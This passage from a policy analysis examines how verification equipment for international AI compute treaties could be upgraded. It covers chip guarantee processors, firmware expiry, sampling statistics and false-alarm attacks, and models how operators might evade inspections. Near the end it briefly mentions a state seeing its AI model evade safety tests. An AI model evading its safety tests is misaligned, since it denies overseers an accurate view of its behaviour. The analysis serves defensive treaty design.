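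For rivals that can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They give an increase from 5% to 10% of the cost as an example of what states might accept. This protects each bloc from a backdoor in the other's processor, but both processors would have to change versions at the same moment, because otherwise a workload that only one version allowed could lock the device.

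### Limits on future rules

An owner may worry less about who signs the rules if some rules can never change. The flexHEG reports propose a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that a chip returns to when its firmware expires. It would always permit small computations. If the baseline were generous enough, the parties might not need extensions, because expiry would no longer shut everything down. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

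The baseline also has a serious security problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that because nobody can revoke it, nobody could fix a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. An operator that knew of a flaw could return to the baseline just by letting its firmware expire, much as browsers fell back to SSL 3.0 when a connection failed. Full shutdown is a safer fallback for the verifier, but it does much more harm to an honest operator that misses a deadline.

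Another limit is a rule that restrictions may only loosen. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, though Petrie's earlier paper uses that word for the counter that stores a minimum firmware version. The parties could get much the same effect by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would be safe from abusive new rules, but the parties could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

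A rule that updates can only loosen limits makes most sense if the first version is very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that governments react to a major AI incident by banning all workloads above a moderate size, then add exceptions for kinds of work they find safe. An operator would gain little by keeping the old version, because it would be the strictest one, unless it had a security flaw. This reverses the usual incentive to downgrade. Over ten years, though, better algorithms could make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the parties would have no way to lower that limit.

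### Equipment that could arrive sooner

The parties might have to begin without flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would replace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work. They think firmware changes or add-on devices could be ready in two to four years if they prove easy to integrate. The existing prototype they mention measures a chip's power use, so the multi-state update process still has to be tested.

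Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips. The six layers of checks they propose are largely independent, so an agreement could in principle replace one while the others continued to work. They also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action taken through a chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using inspectors in place of technical methods that are not ready. It also describes limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The limit would stop the groups from training a model together efficiently but still let each group run a finished model. A verifier could check the limit without seeing any code, so the operator could not delay the check by objecting to new software. The limit would become less effective if researchers found ways to train models with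 less communication.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* separates the equipment that records evidence from the equipment that judges it. Network taps would hash the traffic into and out of groups of AI chips. The taps would have fixed logic and ideally no software, so the operator would have no firmware to roll back. The operator would store the traffic itself. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers at the operator's site.

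Those computers can run new programs, so the parties could change the rules they check without replacing the taps. They could also run newer programs on old records, so an operator hiding a forbidden training run in year two would have to evade that year's programs and any written later. If 1% of the records contain a violation that the new program can detect, checking 300 random records gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Deleting the data wouldn't help the operator, because missing data counts as a failed check in Cankaya's design.

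The inspected party would still have some control over upgrades. Cankaya's design includes a simple check that both sides have signed a program before it runs, so a government could refuse to sign one that would expose it. At least three sets of computers, trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party, would also have to agree before releasing a result. The verifier could refuse to use an outdated program but could not introduce a new one alone.

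The fixed taps, by contrast, cannot be updated, so if their hash function became weak, technicians would have to replace the devices at every site. Cankaya acknowledges that a full design must secure every stage of the equipment's life, but sets no rule for retiring taps, hash functions or old programs.

### A treaty that turns the chips off

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that sets out how verification methods would be upgraded. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and create an international agency to check compliance. The agency's technical staff would propose changes to the verification methods, and an executive council of 15 states would approve them by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a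 seat but no veto.

The council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six could replace a verification method. Six members could also prevent a vote by staying away. Changing the treaty's articles is much harder, since every party has to accept the change.

This upgrade procedure is the fastest in any of these proposals, and probably the hardest for the United States and China to accept, because each would have only one of 15 votes on equipment inside its own data centres. The draft also lets the agency's director-general make some urgent changes alone for 30 days, such as to the limit on training. That power doesn't cover verification methods, so a method that researchers broke overnight would stay in use until the council voted or the agency used a stronger measure.

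If the agency judges that its current methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must turn off the AI hardware. Inspections or other approved checks would then confirm that it stayed off. In the year-seven example, the operator would gain nothing by claiming that its chips supported only the broken report format, because the agency could order the chips shut down. The same order would also shut down honest sites with old chips, and rivals on the council might, for political reasons, press the agency to find a method inadequate.

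The shutdown rule takes effect only when the agency makes that judgement. The draft sets no retirement date for any method, and it leaves many technical details to annexes that MIRI has not fully written. If the agency hesitated to order a shutdown that would cost a powerful member billions of dollars, the old method would stay in use.

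## The cases compared, and a ten-year AI agreement worked through

The nine cases differ in who chose the mode and in who could hold on to an old one.

| Case | Who chose the mode | Who could refuse an upgrade | What happened on failure | How the old option went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK and Logjam | The server, from an offer that an attacker had edited | Server owners | The browser broke off, unless the attacker forged the final check | Browser makers raised the minimum key size, and many owners switched off export keys |
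| POODLE | The browser, after an attacker blocked newer versions | Server owners | The browser retried with an older version | Browser makers turned off SSL 3.0 |
| IKEv2 | The responder, from a list that an attacker could edit | The owner of either end | The connection failed, as after a wrong password | Still in use |
| Tokens and proofs | Whoever made the token or proof | Developers of the checking software | The verifier rejected the token or proof | Developers fixed the algorithm on the verifier's side |
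| AMD server processors | The machine's owner | The machine's owner | Old firmware still started | On Milan, only new hardware removes it |
| Post-quantum migration | System owners, from an approved list | System owners, until the ban | Old algorithms stayed in use | NIST plans a ban after 2035 |
| Nuclear safeguards | The inspected state | The inspected state | Inspectors worked with less information | Letters to each state, with 13 holdouts in June 2025 |
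| Open Skies and chemical weapons | The states that tested a camera; for chemical weapons, the Secretariat | Any testing state; for chemical weapons, no single state | Old cameras stayed in use | Film became scarce; the Secretariat withdrew old items itself |
| Proposed AI chips | The approving states | Any approver, if all must sign | The chip locks, or a smaller group extends the old version | Firmware expiry, which nobody has tried |

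In the three internet protocols, an outsider got two honest parties to use a weak mode. In most of the other cases, the party being checked chose its own mode, and whoever could choose the old option could usually also refuse the new one.

Several of the old options disappeared only after someone published an attack. Retirement dates have a weaker record, since NIST's date for SHA-1 slipped repeatedly and its ban on RSA is still nine years away. The expiry rule in the agreement below therefore rests more on argument than on experience.

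### Where the internet cases carry over

The technical fixes apply to a treaty almost unchanged. Signing the version number and the whole exchange would keep a third state from tampering with inspections.

These repairs don't stop an inspected party that wants the weak mode. A secretariat can raise the minimum, as browser makers did, only if the parties give it that power when they sign the agreement.

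Switching every device to a new version at once is easier under a treaty than on the Internet. The computer scientist Bellovin (2016) warned in *Crypto Agility*, "You can't flash-cut the Internet!", meaning that nobody can switch all its machines at the same time. A treaty secretariat with a chip registry has a list of every covered chip and its owner, so it can set one day for all of them to switch.

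The number of accepted versions matters more in a treaty because the adversary can choose among them. Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest necessary part, since a cheat needs to evade only one. Likewise, if the old version catches 5% of violations, the new one catches 95%, and operators may use either, the agreement catches about 5%.

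### A menu of algorithms or one fixed suite

Engineers disagree about how a protocol should prepare for an algorithm's failure. In *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (IETF RFC 7696), Housley (2015) argues that a protocol should offer a choice of algorithms, because nobody can predict when one will weaken. The protocol should label its algorithms and let the parties move from one to another. A separate document should list the required algorithms, so that engineers can change the list without revising the protocol. Ideally, the list has a primary set and a backup set based on different mathematics, with both installed before the primary set weakens.

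Wi-Fi's first standard had a single encryption method, WEP, instead of a menu, and many other details of the protocol depended on WEP. When WEP turned out to be weak, replacing it took a very large effort.

*WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) describes a VPN program of the same name that takes the opposite approach. It has one fixed set of algorithms and no way to negotiate another, so an attacker has no list to edit. Donenfeld blamed the long series of TLS flaws on the complexity that comes with a choice of algorithms, and WireGuard fits in fewer than 4,000 lines of code. The drawback, which he accepted, is that everyone has to update if one of the algorithms turns out to be flawed.

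When Donenfeld offered WireGuard to the Linux kernel's developers, Bottomley (2018) objected that if an algorithm failed, the developers would have to either cut off everyone who had not updated or rush to add support for a second version, which would make mistakes more likely. He asked for the ability to handle two versions from the start, so that the developers could also test it.

Housley concedes much of the case against menus, including that weak algorithms stay on them far too long and that rarely run code collects bugs nobody notices. In ImperialViolet's *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), notes from a talk, Adam Langley of Google counted 25 ciphers and modes that TLS had acquired over the years, nine of them in active use. His advice was to "have one joint and keep it well oiled", with one algorithm for each job, or perhaps two. Langley also observed that users blame whatever changed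 last, even when the fault is old, so a secretariat that introduces a new format should expect the format to be blamed for older faults.

A fixed suite doesn't guarantee sound software either. *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations* describes tests of eight programs that all follow the same design. The programs behaved differently enough that a registered partner could narrow down which one the other side was running.

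The case for a fixed suite is stronger in an AI agreement, because any menu gives the inspected party a choice. The main drawback is that everyone has to update together, which is manageable when the secretariat knows where all the chips are but serious if one party can block the update. Housley's backup algorithm is still worth having, but every report must carry both signatures so that the operator never chooses between them. Each version would then have one suite with two signature algorithms, and the version number would be the only point of extension, Langley's single joint.

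### Rules for 100,000 chips

Suppose two rival states register 100,000 AI chips, half in each state, at 50 sites of 2,000 chips. They agree to declare every training run above 10^24 operations. Each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second, close to what an H100 sustains in training. All figures in the example are assumptions. The example also assumes that the chips can sign reports reliable enough for a treaty, which is optimistic because Ansari still lists attestation of that quality among the mechanisms that need research.

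| Rule | How it works in the example |
|---|---|
| Floor | The secretariat uses the chip registry to set the oldest version it will accept from each site, before it asks for a report |
| Overlap | The secretariat accepts two versions for 90 days, once every two years |
| Record | The operator and the secretariat sign every request, offer and choice |
| Expiry | A version lapses at the end of its overlap, even if the parties have not agreed on a successor |
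| Selection | A joint random draw picks the chips that inspectors examine |
| Failure | A missing or invalid report leads to a costlier check, never to an older version |

With a new version every two years, there are four changeovers in ten years. The secretariat accepts two versions at once for a total of 360 days, or about a tenth of the agreement's term.

Ninety days is very short compared with past transitions on the internet. Housley reports that SHA-256 took more than five years to go from specification to widespread use, although engineers wrote the specifications and software promptly. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the move from Triple DES to AES, two encryption standards, took 23 years. Ninety days is realistic only if the secretariat has tested the new version on every registered model beforehand. A change that requires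 new chips will take years, and sites waiting for them need the costlier check in the meantime.

Barker and colleagues describe a convenient way to enforce expiry. Each key belongs to one algorithm and has a certificate with an end date, so the verifier's software rejects the old algorithm once the certificates expire. Nobody has to decide anything that day, and a party that wants to keep the old version has to persuade the others to issue new certificates.

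### What a random sample finds

Suppose one government keeps 3% of all the chips on old rules that leave its training runs unlogged. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, these 3,000 exempt chips perform

3,000 × 4×10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3×10^24 operations

which is more than nine times the declaration limit. If a fraction f of the registered chips is exempt and inspectors examine n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one exempt chip is

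1 − (1 − f)^n

If 3% of 100,000 chips are noncompliant (f = 0.03) and inspectors check 100 at random (n = 100), they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one noncompliant chip. If the host picks the 100 chips, it can take them all from the 97,000 compliant ones, and the inspectors may find no violations.

That 95% is the chance over a full quarter, but the exempt chips pass 10^24 operations after 9.6 days. If inspectors spread their 100 checks evenly over the quarter, they will have made about 11 by then, with a 28% chance of having found an exempt chip. With 1,000 checks a quarter, the chance rises to 96%. The government can't improve its odds by using fewer chips. Using half as many halves the chance that each check finds one, but the chips then take twice as long to reach the limit, so inspectors make twice as many checks.

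A thousand checks a quarter is a modest workload. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. It also estimates that a worldwide AI agreement would require checking 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. That is much more than a thousand a quarter because the paper assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips, of which only 10,000 to 100,000 are in violation.

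So that neither side can influence the draw, each state sends the other the hash of a secret random number. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them to select the chips. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was. A state that refuses to reveal its number counts as failing the check.

The draw should use serial numbers from the registry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors compare chips' unique identifiers with the declared inventory, and it also discusses examining samples of chips at the factory. If inspectors picked chips from the racks, they would never select one that the operator had moved to a secret site. A draw from the registry is as likely to select that chip as any other, and the operator would then have to explain its absence. The states should reveal their numbers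 for the draw only once the inspectors are inside the building, since an operator with a day's notice could install the new version on the selected chips.

Sampling misses chips that were never in the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking for them at declared sites by comparing the power each site draws with the power its declared chips should need. An undeclared site with 3,000 H100s would draw roughly 3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres, so the parties would depend on national intelligence and whistleblowers to find it.

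### Refusal

Suppose one state refuses to accept version 2. Version 1 still lapses under the expiry rule, so the secretariat has no acceptable reports from that state's 25 sites. The secretariat sends resident inspectors to count the chips, look for tampering and monitor power use. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each site takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 people on 40-hour weeks, so the 25 sites need 210 people. By comparison, if a pair of inspectors can examine 20 chips a day, they can make all of the quarter's 1,000 random checks in 50 working days.

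A state that refuses version 2 because it fears spying can accept the residents instead for as long as it likes. But refusing gains nothing for a state that wanted to keep version 1 because it had learned to forge the reports, unless it can also fool the residents.

This works only if a refusal binds the refusing state alone. If it blocked version 2 for everyone, the rival's sites would also lose their valid reports, and the secretariat would need 420 residents. The parties should therefore let any willing state use a new version that has passed the agreed tests.

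A state can also turn the residents away, and then no technical rule applies. The other parties have to decide whether to treat the refusal as a withdrawal. Aarne and Petrie consider this less dangerous when chips only report what they do, because rivals can respond at once. They think major states might reject chips that enforce the rules, since one state could find a flaw and veto the fix.

### Claimed incapacity

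An operator may say that 3,000 of its chips cannot run version 2. The registry shows whether the secretariat has tested that chip model. Inspectors can also choose ten of the 3,000 at random and try to install version 2 themselves. If a third of the claims are false, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% are false, the chance drops to 40%. However, those 150 chips would need 193 days to perform 10^24 operations, and the inspectors can test ten more chips every month.

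The test can't distinguish a chip that never supported version 2 from one the operator has damaged so that it no longer does. The rule should therefore treat both chips the same way. When the overlap ends, a chip that can't run the new version either stops or works under resident inspectors until its owner replaces it.

Replacing 3,000 chips would cost an honest operator $90 million, assuming $30,000 a chip. The parties could share the cost through a common fund, which would remove an honest operator's best argument for an exemption. The fund should pay only what the old chips are worth, because otherwise operators would claim incapacity to get new chips.

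### A staged breakdown

An operator could also cut its own network cable and report a fault. The secretariat doesn't need to prove that the fault is deliberate, since every missing report leads to a visit, but the inspectors have to arrive before the silent chips can do much. The time available is the limit divided by the chips' combined speed:

| Chips that stop reporting | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
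|---|---|
| 2,000 (one site) | 14.5 days |
| 10,000 (five sites) | 2.9 days |
| 50,000 (one state) | 14 hours |

These are worst cases, since chips at separate sites train together less efficiently. A visit within a week is soon enough for a single site, but for five sites at once the secretariat would need inspectors already in the country.

If reporting failed across a whole country, inspections could not come in time. The parties would have to agree in advance that chips stop when their reports stop, or that a failure on this scale suspends the agreement until inspectors have visited every site. Either rule would let an outside attacker do great damage by cutting communications, so the sites need a second way to send reports, even if it is only a courier with a disk.

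### Staggered installation

During the overlap, one state might install version 2 in the first week while its rival waits until the last day. If version 2 forbids something that version 1 allowed, the rival can run its 50,000 chips under the old rules for almost 90 days longer. They could perform about 1.6×10^26 operations in that time, 17 times as many as the 3,000 exempt chips could, so a short overlap that covers every chip can be a bigger gap than a permanent exemption for a few.

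The overlap should therefore apply only to the report format, and new training limits should start everywhere on the same day. Even if the parties have only seven days to install an urgent security fix, a state that waits until the deadline still gets about 1.2×10^25 operations from unpatched chips.

The signed record shows which version each site reported and when, but a state could secretly extend version 1 on some of its chips without leaving any trace in the record. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that a party approved an update, whereas proving that the party did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. The random checks would expose a secret extension, provided that inspectors read the version from the chip itself.

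### A false alarm

An attacker can also exploit an upgrade. Suppose that each report carries a single signature, and that a government has secretly broken the backup algorithm but not the current one. It claims that the current algorithm is broken, withholds the method by saying that publication would help criminals, and calls for an immediate switch to the backup. If the secretariat agrees, the government can forge every report from then on. Because the version number has gone up, the attack looks like the opposite of a downgrade.

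Alarms have led people to adopt weaker methods before, without anyone planning it. Housley recalls that BEAST, a real attack on TLS, led many sites to turn off modern algorithms and use older, clearly weaker ones. The haste Bottomley worried about makes such mistakes more likely.

The disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses by Anthropic and OpenAI this month shows how little evidence outsiders may have for judging such a warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. In its statement, Anthropic urges a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Nothing suggests that the warning is false or that the recommended standards are a trap.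 But a rival government can't confirm this from what the companies have published, and a treaty needs a rule that also works when the warning comes from a government with a motive to lie.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why, might seem to solve the problem. In March 2026 Google found that a quantum computer could break a common type of elliptic-curve key with about a twentieth of the qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) that earlier estimates required. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google withheld the attack's design and published a zero-knowledge proof of its size. It also warns that unsubstantiated claims of this kind can themselves be an attack, because a currency depends on public confidence.

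*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits forged a better result about two weeks later. Google's program ran the secret design on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the most resource-intensive operations. Trail of Bits found two bugs in the program. An invalid operation code made it run one of these operations without counting it. The program also let a design erase a qubit in a way that is impossible on a real quantum computer, which made the rest of the design far simpler.

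| | Google's two designs | The forged design |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,175 and 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Expensive operations | 2.7 million and 2.1 million | 0 |

The forged proof passed Google's original checking software under the same verification key as the genuine ones. Its count of zero shows that it is forged, but a forger who wanted people to believe the result could have chosen a plausible number. Google has since fixed the program, and Google's scientific claims still hold.

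Independent work is a better but slower test. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers matched and improved on the withheld designs within about two months. If a government claims a complete break, the secretariat can ask it to forge a signature under a fresh key, but a partial break may take months to confirm.

The agreement can cope with those months because its reports carry two signatures, and an alarm doesn't entitle anyone to drop either of them. The secretariat has three possible responses to an alarm about the current algorithm:

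| What is true | Keep only the current algorithm | Switch to the backup | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is true, and the current algorithm is broken | Reports can be forged | Safe | Safe |
| The alarm is false, and the accuser has broken the backup | Safe | Reports can be forged | Safe |

Requiring both algorithms is safe whether or not the accuser is lying, unless someone has broken both or extracted both keys from the chip. The secretariat can then replace the suspect algorithm at the next scheduled changeover with a successor that the parties chose before the alarm, so the accuser can't use the alarm to influence the choice.

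An alarm about the chips themselves is harder to handle, because nobody can add a second chip quickly. The secretariat would have to send resident inspectors to every site that uses that chip model, including the accusing government's own. This gives governments a reason not to raise false alarms, but one with few chips of that model could still use false alarms to overwork the inspectors.

Aarne and Petrie describe a related difficulty with warnings about AI itself. A state that saw one of its models evade safety tests might want other states to take precautions, but those states could suspect the warning was a trick to slow them down. Signed records of the tests would make the warning more credible.

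### What strict rules cost honest operators

Every rule here treats a fault as something to investigate. If 1% of chips failed to send a valid report each quarter for an innocent reason, such as a dead component or a botched update, the secretariat would have 1,000 of these failures to check every quarter and 40,000 over ten years. If each failed chip stood idle for five days, the operators would lose less than 0.1% of their computing time. The 1% rate is an assumption, because no treaty equipment is in service and nobody has been able to measure it.

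The disputes will do more harm than the idle chips. Suppose inspectors can explain 99% of the innocent failures, and one other failure each quarter is deliberate and stays unexplained. Each quarter then ends with 11 open cases, ten of them against innocent operators. A rival that wants to end the agreement could present all 11 as evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings among the broad problems of AI verification.

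The secretariat could accept more explanations without proof, but a cheating operator would then offer the same ones. More reliable equipment would work better. Aarne and Petrie note that a government can plausibly claim to have lost chips only if some chips really go missing, and the same is true of broken chips. If the parties cut the innocent failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the inspectors would end each quarter with about two open cases, one of them deliberate.
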